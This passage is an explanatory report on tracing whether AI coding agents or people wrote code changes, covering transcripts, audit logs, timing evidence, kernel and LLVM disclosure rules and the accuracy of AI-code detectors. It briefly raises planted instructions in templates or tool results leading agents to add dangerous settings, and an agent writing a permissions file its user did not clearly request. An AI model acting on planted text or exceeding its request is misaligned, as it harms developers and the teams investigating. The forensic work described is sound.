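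The log may not show who wrote the committed code. A session's work can be spread across several commits, and a single commit can include work from several sessions. Baumann and colleagues could match sessions unambiguously to committed lines in only 47.7% of cases. In 25.0% of sessions, people wrote all the committed code and used the agent for other work, such as explaining code or running Git commands. A link between a session and a commit is therefore weak evidence that the agent wrote the lines.

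To trace individual lines, the researchers replayed every write and edit in a session in order, marked the lines each one introduced, and compared the result with the committed file. About 59% of the lines agents produced survived into commits. Investigators can use the same method when a file no longer matches any single tool call because of later edits. The replay can fail if a person and an agent changed the file at the same time.

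Keeping logs longer would help investigators, but the logs can contain secrets. In *Soei*, Khan and K S (2026) examined 45 Copilot agent sessions on one developer's workstation at Intel. Strings that looked like passwords or access tokens appeared in 1,326 records from 16 sessions, often because the agent had repeated them in its own messages.

The researchers built a smaller log that leaves out all prompts and file contents and replaces file paths with hashes. It took up a fifth of the space and contained no matches for the credential patterns. As in Git, each entry includes the previous one's hash, which exposes later changes to the log. A log like this could help show which session changed a file, but not what anyone had asked the agent to do.

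### Why closeness in time is weak evidence

When no transcript mentions a file, one shortcut is to attribute it to whichever agent was running at about the time it appeared. Khan and K S tested a similar shortcut on their 45 sessions to find which sessions had used files written in earlier ones. Their timing rule linked two sessions if the second began within ten minutes of the end of the first. For comparison, they also linked two sessions if one had read a file that the other had been the last to write.

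The comparison method found 24 linked pairs. The timing rule flagged seven pairs, and six of those were among the 24, but it missed the other 18. The median gap between writing a file and reading it in another session was 8.8 days, and only 4.5% of the gaps were ten minutes or less.

The paper also calls its comparison method content lineage, but the prototype matched file paths, not hashes of the contents, so it would still link two sessions if a person had replaced the file between them. The figures come from one developer using one agent, and they concern file reuse, not authorship. Still, they suggest that investigators who examine only today's sessions could miss the source of an agent's odd behavior, because the agent may have loaded a settings file from a session last week.

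Timing can also point to the wrong session, because sessions often stay open for a long time. In the same study, 19 of the 45 sessions lasted more than 24 hours. Suppose an agent's session is open for eight of a team's ten working hours. A file that a colleague writes by hand at a random moment during those ten hours has an 80% chance of falling within the session, while a file that the agent writes is certain to. Finding that a file was written during the session therefore gives a likelihood ratio of 1.25 in favor of the agent, which barely changes the odds.

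A match with one specific action is much stronger evidence. If the agent wrote files 40 times during those ten hours, a colleague's file would have the same timestamp, to the second, as one of those writes only about once in 900 times. The agent's own write should match almost every time, which gives a ratio of about 900. This assumes the timestamps are reliable to the second, and often they are not. For example, when Git unpacks a project, it normally gives the files the time of unpacking instead of the time they were written.

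### A worked example: tracing the settings file

This invented case uses `.claude/settings.json`, the file from the earlier custody log. R. Osei found it on a shared build server on the morning of 4 June. Its modification time is 22:14:09 the previous evening, by a server clock that runs 40 seconds fast. The file allows the project's code formatter to run without a permission prompt. The project keeps no line-level authorship records, and nobody has committed the file.

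The investigator, M. Brandt, starts with the file's owner, which is developer Petra Lang's account. Lang doesn't recognise the file. Her home folder on the server contains three Claude Code transcripts from that evening.

Brandt searches copies of the transcripts for the file's name. One contains a request to write `/srv/app/.claude/settings.json`. Any copy of the project could have a file called `.claude/settings.json`, but the full path identifies the copy on the build server.

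The transcript contains no hash of the file, but the tool call includes the complete text to write. Brandt saves that text as a new file and computes its SHA-256 hash, which matches the one in the custody log. The match does not prove that this call wrote the file, because somebody could have pasted in the same text. A mismatch would not have ruled out the session either, since one added space changes the hash.

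The tool call's result is timestamped 22:14:09 and shows no error. This time and the file's modification time both come from the server's clock, so the clock being 40 seconds off does not affect the comparison. Brandt checks the result because a request alone does not show that anything happened. Khan and K S found that 40 of 3,548 requested edits had no recorded success.

**Prompt.** Brandt now follows the links backwards. *Claude Code Transcript Format*, an unofficial description, lists a `uuid` for each entry and a `parentUuid` that points to the preceding one. With shortened identifiers, the relevant entries are:

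| Entry | Parent | Server time | Contents |
|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | e0 | 22:12:40 | Typed request to stop the formatter asking for permission every time |
| e2 | e1 | 22:12:58 | Tool call to read the formatter's configuration |
| e3 | e2 | 22:12:59 | Text of that configuration |
| e4 | e3 | 22:14:08 | Tool call to write `settings.json` |
| e5 | e4 | 22:14:09 | Result of the write, with no error |

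The format uses the type "user" both for text a person types and for tool results. The last "user" entry before the write is e3, which is only the contents of a file. Brandt reads it in case someone has planted an instruction there, finds only formatting options, and continues back to e1.

The request in e1 does not mention a settings file. The agent inferred from a more general instruction that it should write one, which may be why Lang doesn't recognise the result. She had also allowed the agent to edit files without asking, so she may not have noticed when it wrote the file.

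All the evidence so far comes from one server, and most of it from files that Lang's account can change. The server also keeps an operating-system audit log, which it forwards immediately to a separate machine that neither Lang nor the agent can write to. An entry there shows that a process called `claude`, running under Lang's account, wrote to the same path. The separate machine received the entry at 22:13:29 by its own accurate clock, which is 22:14:09 on the server's clock, which runs 40 seconds fast. Another entry shows that the process started from a login from Lang's workstation at 21:50.

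Brandt can now report that a Claude Code session under Lang's account wrote the file while carrying out a request typed in that session. The transcript shows the file's content and the request, and the audit log independently confirms the program, account, path and time.

If Osei had found the file on 10 July, Claude Code would normally have deleted the transcript already, and Anthropic's standard 30-day retention period would have expired too. The audit log would still show that `claude` wrote the file, but without the transcript Brandt could not tell whether Lang had asked for something like it, the agent had acted unasked, or it had followed instructions in another text. GitHub's audit log would not help, because nobody had pushed the file.

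If the audit log were missing instead, the reconstruction would be just as detailed, but it would depend on a transcript that Lang or an intruder in her account could have edited. Even with both records, Brandt cannot prove that Lang was at the keyboard. The login record points to her workstation, but anyone using it under her account would have left the same entries.

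## The view that a named person must answer for a change, whatever wrote it

Brandt could not prove that Petra Lang was at the keyboard when the settings file appeared. Some maintainers would reply that nobody on the project needs to know. Because the session ran under Lang's account, they would expect her to explain the file, fix it if it is wrong and take the blame if it did harm, whether she typed it herself or an agent wrote it for her.

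People who hold this view argue that somebody must be able to explain a line when a reviewer asks about it, must have vouched for the right to submit the code, which a company may claim to own, and must repair the change if it breaks something a year later. An agent can write explanations and patches, but its session may have ended long ago, and it cannot pay damages or lose a reputation.

Supporters also argue that rules about tools are unenforceable. A project that treats generated code differently has to recognise it, and the detector described earlier would flag about two human commits for every agent commit it caught. Labels depend on contributors being honest. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and Git, argued in January 2026 that documentation would never stop low-quality AI submissions because the people who send them do not label them, according to Linuxstans' *Linux Kernel Quits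 Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains*.

A maintainer can enforce the duty to answer for a change by asking the contributor questions about it. A contributor who can't explain the patch fails this test, whether the code came from a model, a website or a colleague. However, a contributor who doesn't understand the patch might still pass by pasting the questions into a model and sending back its replies.

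### What a sign-off asserts

Many open-source projects already have a way to put a person's name behind a change, the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO). Linux introduced it in 2004, after the software company SCO had claimed that Linux contained its code. The certificate is a short text that contributors accept by ending a commit message with a line such as `Signed-off-by: Petra Lang <petra@example.org>`. The signer certifies that at least one of these is true:

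- The signer created the contribution, wholly or partly, and has the right to submit it under the project's licence.
- The contribution is based on earlier work that, to the signer's knowledge, has a suitable licence, and the signer has the right to submit it with any changes.
- Somebody else who certified one of these things passed it on, and the signer has not changed it.

The signer also agrees that the project may keep a public record of the contribution and the sign-off indefinitely.

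By signing off, a person therefore claims the right to submit the code. The signer need not have written it, since two of the three options cover other people's work, and does not vouch for its correctness. In Linux, a patch often passes through several maintainers before reaching the main project, and each adds a sign-off, so the sign-offs also record who handled it.

The certificate is hard to apply to generated code. A person who asked a model for a function may be unsure whether that counts as creating it "in part". Hackaday's *New Linux Kernel Rules Put The Onus On Humans For AI Tool* (2026) mentions the concern that a model may copy code from a program with an incompatible licence. Reading the function carefully will not reveal such copying, so the signer can accept the legal risk but has no way to measure it.

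### The Linux kernel's rules

Linux kernel developers agreed at a meeting in late 2025 that human accountability for patches was non-negotiable, according to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026). Linus Torvalds merged the first written rules on 10 February 2026, according to the history log of *coding-assistants.rst*.

*AI Coding Assistants*, in the Linux kernel documentation (version online on 5 November 2026), states that "AI agents MUST NOT add Signed-off-by tags", because only humans can legally certify the DCO. The person submitting the patch must review all the generated code, make sure it meets the licensing requirements, add their own sign-off and take "full responsibility for the contribution". An assistant that finds a bug may write, test and commit a fix, but "must never send anything itself".

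The rule on disclosure changed twice within the year:

| Version | What a contributor had to disclose |
|---|---|
| February 2026 | The agent and model, in the form `Assisted-by: AGENT_NAME:MODEL_VERSION` |
| September 2026 | Only that a language model helped, as `Assisted-by: LLM` |
| November 2026 | No tag, but separate guidelines still ask for openness about where content came from |

Those separate guidelines, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, apply when a tool created a meaningful amount of a contribution. Examples include a function from a chatbot and a file generated by an assistant and then cleaned up by a person. Contributors should explain the origin of such content in the changelog or the cover letter (an email that introduces a set of patches). The guidelines suggest naming the tools, and the kernel documentation advises contributors who are in doubt to "choose transparency".

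An investigator reading kernel history therefore has to check which version of the rule applied when the contributor submitted a patch. Even during the months when the rule required a tag, a missing tag was weak evidence that a patch had no AI help. Linuxstans, citing a count by the news site LWN, reports that 1,884 of 18,533 changesets for Linux 7.3 carried a tag, or about 10%. Suppose that half of the patches had AI help and that every tag was truthful. Of every 100 patches, 10 would have a tag, and 40 of the other 90 would also have had AI help. A missing tag would then lower the probability of AI help only from 50% to 44%.

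Some contributors had never read the rule, and others feared a backlash if they admitted using AI. In July, Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* reported that at least one maintainer was also removing the tags before applying patches. An unmarked commit in the kernel's history may therefore have come from someone who disclosed using AI.

### Projects that chose other rules

LLVM, a widely used set of tools for building compilers, also puts responsibility on a person but keeps the label. It adopted its policy after poor AI-assisted contributions increased in 2025. Phoronix's *LLVM Adopts "Human In The Loop" Policy For AI/Tool-Assisted Contributions* quotes the central rule: "The contributor is always the author and is fully accountable for their contributions." Contributors must review everything a model generated before asking anyone else to, and be able to answer questions about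 it.

LLVM also expects contributors to label work with substantial tool-generated content, for example with an "Assisted-by" line that names the assistant. LLVM says the labels are meant to help reviewers, "not to track which parts of LLVM are generated". An investigator can use them as leads, but LLVM does not intend them as a complete record.

NetBSD, another operating system, has banned AI-generated code since 2024, and the computer maker System76 has banned AI content in its desktop environment COSMIC, according to iXBT's *Линус Торвальдс отменил обязательную маркировку ИИ-кода в Linux* (2026). Under a ban, generated code is unacceptable even if a person is willing to answer for it. Whether AI wrote a change therefore determines whether the project can keep it, whereas in Linux it mainly affects how closely a reviewer reads the change.

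Bans on AI-written code are hard to enforce, as supporters of the responsibility view predict, because a project can't reliably detect undisclosed AI code. A ban may still reduce the amount of such code, since honest contributors will comply even if nobody checks, and a project that discovers a breach has a clear reason to remove the code. But a ban doesn't help a maintainer tell whether a particular unexplained file breaches it.

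### Whether the commit should name the tool

People who agree that a human must answer for a change still disagree about what the commit should record. Supporters of disclosing AI use argue that it changes how people review. In 2025 the kernel developer Sasha Levin submitted a patch without disclosing that a language model had written all of it, including the changelog. The code worked but slowed the kernel down. Torvalds accepted that reviewers had not examined it properly, partly because nothing identified it as AI-generated, according to a Tom's Hardware article reposted by SoylentNews. Everyone knew who was responsible for the patch, but knowing this did not lead anyone to check it more carefully.

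Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, made this case in July 2026 when his colleague Jeff Layton proposed dropping the tag. Layton (2026) objected that not everyone followed the rule and that the tag gave AI companies free advertising. Kroah-Hartman replied that he didn't care if contributors made up a name. He wanted a "signal" that someone had used a language model, so that he could review the patch accordingly. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that by October he supported removing the tag.

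A single tag also gives a reviewer little detail. Konstantin Ryabitsev, another kernel developer, replied to Corbet's message with an example that listed the model's tasks, `Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]`. A year earlier, in a 2025 discussion of a tool disclosure tag, he had argued that such information belonged in the cover letter, which has more room. In October, Torvalds explained in the description of one of his own patch sets that Claude Code had produced the code, tests, review and first draft of the text under his direction.

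Laurent Pinchart, who opposes the use of generative AI in open-source work, was the main objector when the kernel project dropped the tag. He wanted the project to require disclosure in another form. He argued that a rule makes the project's expectations clear to contributors and remains useful even if some people cheat. Torvalds answered that the project would not make rules against particular tools, and that he expects people "to understand what they are doing". In an earlier thread that Pinchart also took part in, two other developers had argued that a tool's involvement is irrelevant once the code is in the project's history, even if it matters during review.

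A tool's involvement can still matter to investigators, and disclosure is easier to miss when it appears only in a cover letter. A Git history contains commit messages but usually not cover letters, so they have to search the mailing-list archive as well as the repository to find out whether a kernel contributor disclosed AI help.

Matt Cockayne, a software developer, keeps his coding agent's name out of commits because he requires every commit in his projects to belong to a human who takes full responsibility for it. In *AI attribution belongs in the docs, not the commit*, Cockayne (2026) compares documentation to a film's credits, which list everyone who contributed, and a commit to the signature on a contract, which shows who is liable. His agent adds itself as co-author by default, so he has written an instruction telling it not to.

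Cockayne explained the distinction in response to a bug report. One of his programs uses a model to write reference pages, and it had been listing the model as the author instead of the human. He restored the human authors and kept the model as an additional author, with an option to omit it. He also credits agents in design documents and discloses in his automated replies to public bug reports that an agent wrote them. Outside contributors may still name AI tools in their own commits.

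Under Cockayne's policy, a project is open about using AI in general but hides its use in individual commits. A commit that carries an AI marker therefore suggests that an outside contributor made it or that an agent ran without the usual instruction.

### What a name leaves unanswered

Suppose the settings file had arrived in a commit with Lang's sign-off and let an outsider run commands on the build server. Under the responsibility rule, Lang has to remove the file and explain it to the team. If she says she has never seen it, the rule cannot show whether she is right. The command `git commit -s` adds a sign-off automatically from the name in Git's settings, so Lang, her agent and a thief using her computer would all produce the same line. The kernel project forbids agents to add sign-offs, but one added by an agent anyway would look like any other.

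The denial also creates a problem for the view. Few people would blame Lang for a commit that a thief made with her access token, so the project has to find out whether somebody had taken over her account before it can decide whether to hold her responsible. In disputed cases, the rule depends on the same logs and transcripts that it seemed to make unnecessary.

The name on a change is also a poor guide to what else needs checking. If a stranger planted an instruction in a template that ten developers use, the developers' agents might add the same dangerous setting under ten different names. Searching all of Lang's commits would turn up years of harmless work and miss the changes made under the other nine developers' names. The security team needs to know which session, model and instructions the changes have in common.

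Assigning blame also does not remove the cause. Lang may promise to review more carefully, but a nightly job with the same instructions and permissions could write the file again the next night. She can prevent that only if someone has worked out that the job wrote the file.

Supporters can reply that naming a person gives a security investigation a place to start, and was never meant to replace one. Lang knows which agents she runs and may be able to hand over their transcripts. If she expects to answer for their work, she also has a reason to keep those transcripts longer than the default 30 days. Where several maintainers must pass a patch along, as in Linux, someone who steals one contributor's account still has to get the code past somebody else.

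They can also point to the kernel's reliance on trust. One participant in the kernel's debate over the tag wrote that contributors who deceive maintainers can expect their patches to face a higher bar or be rejected outright. This penalty works best against people who have a reputation to lose, and Linux 7.3 alone had nearly 800 first-time contributors. Torvalds has suggested giving low priority to patches from people who do not know the kernel, and making it harder for newcomers to contribute. These measures may reduce careless submissions, but an intruder who has taken over an established contributor's account would benefit from the trust the contributor has earned.

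## Whether evidence from the artifact holds up in real repositories

When nobody kept logs and the person named on a change denies writing it, an investigator has only the change itself. Some trained detectors score above 99% on code, but mostly on collections that researchers assembled for the purpose. In October 2026, Horikawa and colleagues tried detectors on the histories of ordinary projects, and the detectors did much worse.

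### A test on 7.8 million commits

The researchers began with public repositories in which a coding agent had opened at least one pull request. They kept 1,226 that dated from before 29 March 2020 and had stayed active, and collected 7,837,946 commits from three 15-month periods. The last period ran from June 2025 to August 2026, when coding agents were in wide use. They counted a commit as an agent's if it came from the account of Copilot, Cursor, Devin or Google Jules, or named Claude as co-author. Claude Code made 141,034 of the agent commits, Copilot 27,179 and Devin 75.

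They then removed the markers, along with links to the tools and standard template text. They trained each detector on some repositories and tested it on others, so that none could succeed by recognising a project's house style. The main test used 2.7 million commits from the last period, 5.9% of them made by agents.

The best ROC AUC, 0.859, came from TF-IDF, which weighs each word by how distinctive it is. The method scored 0.716 using only the code changes and 0.859 using only the commit messages, so adding the code to the messages did not improve the ranking.

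A second detector, which used decision trees and 32 features, reached 0.792. A version that used only three numbers (words in the commit message, lines changed and files changed) reached 0.789. The typical Claude Code message had 73 words, compared with 10 for people in the same repositories. When the researchers compared only commits from the same repository and month, with messages and changes of similar size, the 32-feature detector's AUC for Claude Code fell from 0.786 to 0.543, which is close to guessing. For Copilot it fell from 0.824 to 0.692.

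In practice, a flag mostly means that a commit has a long message and a large change. Such a detector would have almost nothing to analyze for the settings file on the build server, because the file is tiny and nobody had committed it.

OpenAI's gpt-6-sol, a general-purpose model, did about as well as the decision trees. On the same sample of 4,000 commits, gpt-6-sol reached an AUC of 0.802 after seeing 16 labelled examples and the decision trees reached 0.783, a difference within the margin of error.

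### What a flag is worth

The most precise detector was right about 33.2% of the commits it flagged. As the first section calculated, such a flag multiplies the odds that a commit is an agent's by about eight. An investigator who wanted 95% of flags to be right would need odds of 19 to 1 after the flag, which takes a far larger multiplier:

```
ratio needed = (0.95 / 0.05) / (0.059 / 0.941)
             = 19 / 0.0627
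             = about 300
```

To reach a likelihood ratio of 300 while catching half of the agents' commits, a detector could wrongly flag only about 1.7 of every 1,000 human commits, whereas this one wrongly flags about 63.

The same flag means different things in different projects. The table assumes that the detector works equally well in each.

| Agents' share of commits | Chance that a flagged commit is an agent's | Chance that an unflagged commit is an agent's | Ratio needed for 95% precision |
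|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 0.5% | about 1,900 |
| 5.9% | 33% | 3% | about 300 |
| 20% | 66% | 12% | 76 |
| 50% | 89% | 35% | 19 |

Where agents make half of all commits, an unflagged commit still has a 35% chance of being an agent's, so the lack of a flag does not rule out an agent. To interpret a flag or its absence, an investigator first needs to estimate the share of commits that agents make in that repository. Counting markers usually underestimates this share.

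### Agents it has not seen, and later months

A detector's training data cannot include agents released later. To simulate this, Horikawa and colleagues left one agent at a time out of training, together with every repository in which it appeared. The decision trees then reached an AUC of 0.702 for Claude Code and 0.706 for Copilot. TF-IDF, the best method on agents seen in training, fell to 0.524 for Claude Code and 0.630 for Copilot.

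A cut-off score chosen using the other agents also worked badly for Claude Code, and the decision trees caught only 0.5% of its commits. The detectors still scored 0.893 or above on Cursor, Devin and Google Jules, but those tests contained few agent commits. The detectors had also trained on Claude Code's long messages, which may have helped them recognise other wordy agents. Ghaleb's AgenTag did better on unfamiliar agents, but every pull request in that test came from an agent, so it did not have to tell agents from people.

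Performance also changed over time. A detector trained on data from June 2025 had an AUC of 0.83 for Copilot in July 2025 and 0.61 in May 2026. It recovered to 0.78 by August without retraining. The most likely cause is a change in how Copilot's work reached the main branch. The share of Copilot's messages with a line reading "Initial plan" fell from 26.3% in February to 8.8% in April, then rose again. If that explanation is right, the detector was partly recognising Copilot's template.

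A detector's precision can rise even as its flags become weaker evidence, because precision also depends on how common the agent's commits are. For Claude Code, the June 2025 detector's precision rose from 0.028 to 0.320 while the agent's share of the test commits grew from 0.3% to 10.8%. These figures imply that a flag multiplied the odds that Claude Code wrote a commit by roughly 10 at the start and roughly 4 at the end.

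Retraining helps some detectors. On commits from August 2026, the TF-IDF detector scored 0.631 for Claude Code when trained on June 2025 alone, and 0.801 when trained on everything up to July 2026. Detection of Copilot did not clearly improve. Retraining needs fresh labelled commits, and the labels come from authorship markers, so it helps least with agents that leave no markers.

### Why laboratory scores run higher

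Laboratory collections usually contain about as much machine code as human code. The SemEval training set had 238,000 human samples and 262,000 machine samples, each written wholly by one or the other, according to *FMI_SU_Yotkova_Kastreva at SemEval-2026 Task 13*. Chauhan and Nur report that, on the competition's unfamiliar test data, their detector caught 93.8% of the machine samples and wrongly flagged 24% of the human ones, for a precision of 79.4%. If agents wrote 5.9% of the samples, the same error rates would give a precision of about 20%.

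Detectors also score higher on familiar material, which is why Chauhan and Nur's detector did better on validation data than on the test set. *Dream at SemEval-2026 Task 13* reports an F1 of 0.789 for its best system and 0.305 for a standard baseline on new languages and kinds of software. For *AICD Bench*, Orel, Azizov and colleagues (2026) gathered two million samples from 77 models to test detectors on such unfamiliar code, and judged the detectors' performance "far below practical usability".

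Markers that identify the AI tool can inflate a detector's score unnoticed if they are left in the text. When Horikawa and colleagues left in the co-author and "Initial plan" lines, the AUC for Copilot among commits of similar size rose from 0.737 to 0.907. A weighted average can also hide errors. Their best detector had a weighted F1 of 0.919 on a test where two thirds of its flags were wrong, because human commits dominate that average.

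The "human" labels are unreliable because some of those commits may be undisclosed agent work. If some of the false alarms are such commits, more of the detector's alarms are correct than the test counts. The detector may also miss a larger share of agent commits than the test shows, if undisclosed ones resemble human commits more closely than disclosed ones do.

Using older code as the human sample avoids most of the mislabelling but makes it easier to tell agents' work from people's. Agents' commits were easier to distinguish from human commits made in 2023 and 2024 (AUC 0.841) than from recent ones (0.792). People have since started writing longer commit messages and making larger changes.

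### Editing, reformatting and imitation

Laboratory snippets are usually raw model output, while developers have often edited the code in a repository. In *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found code that a comment credited to an AI tool and matched it with older human code from the same project. The two differed little or not at all on most of 77 measures, whereas laboratory studies had found clearer differences. One explanation they offer is that developers rework a model's suggestions to fit the surrounding code. The AI files did contain more comments. All the AI code came from developers who chose to credit the tool, and those who don't may work differently.

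Files that mix human and AI code are even harder to classify. In *From Tokens to Files*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested existing detectors on files written entirely by a model and on human files in which a model had reworked or filled in passages. The strongest trained detector had an AUC of at least 0.945 on the fully AI-written files, but only 0.647 and 0.565 on the two kinds of mixed file. A short AI passage has little effect on a score averaged over a whole file. The model also picks up names and layout from the surrounding human code, which makes the passage itself weaker evidence.

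Six methods based on token probabilities did no better than guessing, with average scores between 0.475 and 0.518. They rely on machine-written code being more predictable than human-written code, which was not true of these files.

Xu and colleagues' own method corrects for predictability. They tune one copy of a small language model on machine-written code and another on human code, then compare the probabilities that the two copies give each token:

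```
score = log(probability from machine-tuned copy)
      - log(probability from human-tuned copy)
```

If both copies give a bracket a probability of 0.98, the bracket scores zero even though it is highly predictable. If the machine-tuned copy gives a word in a comment 0.20 and the human-tuned copy gives it 0.05, the word's score is positive and counts towards AI authorship. Small programs then combine the token scores into scores for lines, blocks and files.

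The best version caught 48.4% of files with AI involvement at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of human files. Putting every file into a uniform layout lowered AUC by only 3.5 points. The proportion of AI code had a much larger effect. On mixed files, the macro F1 was about 51% where a model had written less than a fifth of the file, and 78% where it had written at least four fifths.

Detectors can also overstate how much of a file an AI wrote. In the SemEval task with mixed and disguised code, Skurla and colleagues found that their system did worst on samples that mixed human and AI code, and most often confused them with fully machine-written ones. A developer who accepted a few AI suggestions could therefore appear to have submitted a fully generated file.

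Orel and colleagues included code from models prompted or trained to write like a person. They single out this disguised code and mixed code as cases where detectors remain far from usable.

### The open-tv dispute and the cost of a false accusation

In the media-player dispute from the first section, the maintainer and the contributor disagreed about whether a change was AI-generated or written with some AI help. The maintainer judged 8,770 added lines to be generated, while the contributor admitted only to autocompletion. The project was open-tv, now called Fred TV. According to its page, the maintainer had worked on it alone and unpaid for two years.

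A detector would probably not have settled the argument. Size is one of the main things detectors respond to, and the maintainer could already see it. Detectors add little when the changes being compared are of similar size. A research dataset that treats unmarked commits as human would have labelled these commits human. Horikawa and colleagues conclude that the available evidence does not resolve the conflict.

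The maintainer could have closed the request without deciding who wrote it, because one unpaid person may reasonably refuse to review 8,770 lines from anybody. By giving AI as the reason for a decision about workload, the maintainer made a public claim about the contributor's honesty.

Many maintainers make such judgements on little evidence. In *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, Raskin, Devroey and Vanderose (2026) searched 10,000 popular repositories for pull requests that somebody had labelled or retitled as AI "slop", meaning low-quality generated work. They found 1,786 such pull requests by 1,074 contributors in 76 repositories. Most had no stated reason for the judgement. The reasons maintainers did give ranged from a failed build to "looks AI to me".

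Contributors had disclosed AI use in 14% of these cases. The others have no disclosure to check the label against, so nobody can calculate how many accusations were false. "Slop" is also a judgement of quality, so some of the labelled requests may have deserved rejection regardless of who or what wrote them.

Under a policy that Brethorst (2025) wrote for the Open Transit Software Foundation, maintainers may reject a contribution just because it seems AI-generated to them, without giving reasons. Weak evidence may be enough to justify a rejection, since no project has to accept a contribution. But the rule gives a wrongly suspected contributor no chance to reply, and the same evidence would be a poor basis for disciplining an employee.

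A mistake can also misdirect an investigation. If a team wrongly concludes that an agent wrote a malicious file, it may search agent sessions while a person with a stolen token keeps access.

Running a detector routinely would produce many such mistakes. At the error rate of Horikawa and colleagues' most precise detector, a person who makes 50 commits without AI would have a 96% chance of being falsely flagged at least once if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, because someone who habitually writes long, careful messages would get many false flags, while others might get none. Ten flags against that writer may therefore be little stronger as evidence than one.

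### Ranking changes and combining signals

Even with these figures, a team can use the scores to decide what to check first. Suppose it has 10,000 commits, 590 of them written by agents, and time to review 100. A random hundred would contain about six agent commits, while the hundred that the decision trees scored highest would contain about 32. More than 550 agent commits would still go unread. The ranking is useful for finding some undisclosed agent work, but it can't determine the origin of a particular file.

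A flag from a better detector would be stronger evidence. Xu and colleagues' method has a detection rate of 48.4% at 1% false alarms, so a flag multiplies the odds of AI involvement by about 48. If 5.9% of files had AI involvement, a flagged file would have a 75% chance of being one of them. If half did, the chance would be 98%. The false-alarm rate also stayed below 1% on human code from outside their test. Among 19,445 files from repositories created before 2022, the method wrongly flagged between 0.55% and 0.81%, depending on the version.

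Xu and colleagues call their results an upper bound on performance in use. On an outside collection of files that people and models had written together, their best version caught 19.1% at the same false-alarm rate, which would lower the 75% to about 54%. The worst false-alarm rate for a single programming language was about ten times the overall rate. Highlighted lines are less reliable than the verdict on a whole file, because the method wrongly marked 17% of lines in the old human code. The method also depends heavily on comments, so it would probably be weaker on a file like `settings.json`, which has none.

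Investigators rarely rely on a single clue, and several together can provide enough evidence if they are independent. Three independent signals that each multiply the odds by eight would together multiply them by 512, more than the 300 needed. Signals are independent here only if, among commits by the same kind of author, one is no more common where another is present. Signals from a single commit seldom meet this condition. For example, large changes tend to have long messages, and a careful developer may write both long messages and many comments.

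Evidence from outside the artifact is more likely to be independent. In the earlier example, a file's timestamp matched, to the second, the time of one of an agent's writes, which gave a likelihood ratio of about 900. That match alone would raise the odds that the agent wrote the file from 1 to 16 to about 56 to 1. A detector's flag could raise the odds further, but the investigator would hardly need it.

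### A test that would settle the matter

Horikawa and colleagues note that recognising commits whose markers they had removed differs from recognising undisclosed agent use. They plan to inspect high-scoring "human" commits by hand. That may reveal markers their rules missed, but it won't settle a case like open-tv, where people who have read the code disagree.

A decisive test would need commits whose origin somebody had recorded independently. Developers could agree to have all their work on their usual projects recorded for several months, writing some changes by hand and others with agents. They would edit the agents' work as they normally do, and leave out the markers. Researchers would freeze the detector and its threshold beforehand, then apply them to later commits, including some by agents absent from the detector's training data.

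The researchers should report how many times more likely the detector is to flag an agent commit than a human one. At an agent share of 5.9%, a flag alone could support a finding if that ratio were near 300, while a ratio near 8 would confirm that detectors are useful only for ranking. The researchers should also compare changes of similar size to see whether the detector responds to anything besides length.

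A test on about 1,800 commits known to be human could be enough. If a detector flagged none of them, researchers could be 95% confident that its false-alarm rate was below the required 1.7 in 1,000. The commits would have to come from many developers, because a detector that mistakes one person's style for an agent's will flag that person's work repeatedly.

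## Whether records can be believed when the tool, account or machine may be at fault

A detector's flag is rarely enough to establish who wrote a change, so investigators depend heavily on records, which can also be wrong. Errors can come from tampering or from ordinary software that mislabels a commit, drops a line during a merge or runs several agents under one account.

### A false credit from a text editor

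In spring 2026, Microsoft's code editor Visual Studio Code (VS Code) credited the AI assistant Copilot with work it had not done. The editor's `git.addAICoAuthor` setting adds a "Co-authored-by: Copilot" line to commits. According to It's FOSS's *Typical Microsoft! Turns Out VS Code Was Adding Copilot*, Microsoft introduced the setting in March, off by default. In April a product manager proposed changing the default to "all", which adds the line after any AI interaction, even a single inline completion. Another member of the team, Dmitriy Vasyura, merged the change without a release note.

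The new default would have produced many more markers, but a bug caused the plainly false ones. In a notice on the project's GitHub page (issue 314311), quoted in Attested Delivery, Microsoft said the bug "attributed non-Copilot code completions to Copilot", even for users who had switched AI features off. The editor added the marker after the developer had finished the commit message, so nobody could remove it before the commit was made.

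| Date or version | What happened |
|---|---|
| March, version 1.110 | Microsoft adds the setting, off by default |
| 16 April | Vasyura merges the new default, "all" |
| Version 1.117 | The new default reaches users |
| Version 1.118 | Microsoft turns the default off again |
| 6 May, version 1.119 | Microsoft releases permanent fixes |

It's FOSS, writing before version 1.119 came out, expected the reversal in that version, but Microsoft's notice places it one version earlier. The notice is the better guide because it lists what each release changed. The release notes in Microsoft's *Visual Studio Code 1.119* (2026) mention neither the reversal nor the fixes. Whether testing caught the bug is also unresolved. The notice says it did not, but Windows Central's *This could cost people their jobs* reports a comment in which Vasyura confirmed that it did.

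An investigator who finds a Copilot line from that period should check which version of the editor made the commit. The date alone is not enough, because an outdated editor could have kept adding the line after 6 May. One developer quoted by Windows Central feared appearing to have used an AI tool without their employer's approval. A person in that position could point to the editor's version, the setting that disabled AI, and a usage log with no Copilot requests.

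Correcting a false marker can break other records. 3GPP, a body that sets mobile-phone standards, found the line in one of its commits and opened an issue, *Revert commit message due to a bug in VS code*, to replace the message. Replacing it changes the hash of that commit and every later one, so any record that refers to the old hashes no longer matches.

### Markers that go missing

An agent may leave no marker. Users can switch markers off, and *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) notes that agents often commit through an ordinary shell command, with or without identifying themselves. Some agents vary the capitalisation of "Co-authored-by", so a search for markers should ignore case.

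Merging can remove an existing marker. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026), which looks for AI involvement in security fixes, explains that after a squash or rebase, the main branch contains only the message the merge produced. Whether the original co-author lines survive depends on how the project composes that message, so the study could count only the lines that survived.

A squash can also attach a marker to the wrong lines. Martian Software, a developer's website, describes a small program that adds a label such as `[AI:Codex]` to the developer's name when an agent commits. If the agent squashes a series of commits by both of them, every line gets the label, including those the developer typed, whereas no line gets it if the developer does the squash. Either way, `git blame` misattributes some of the lines.

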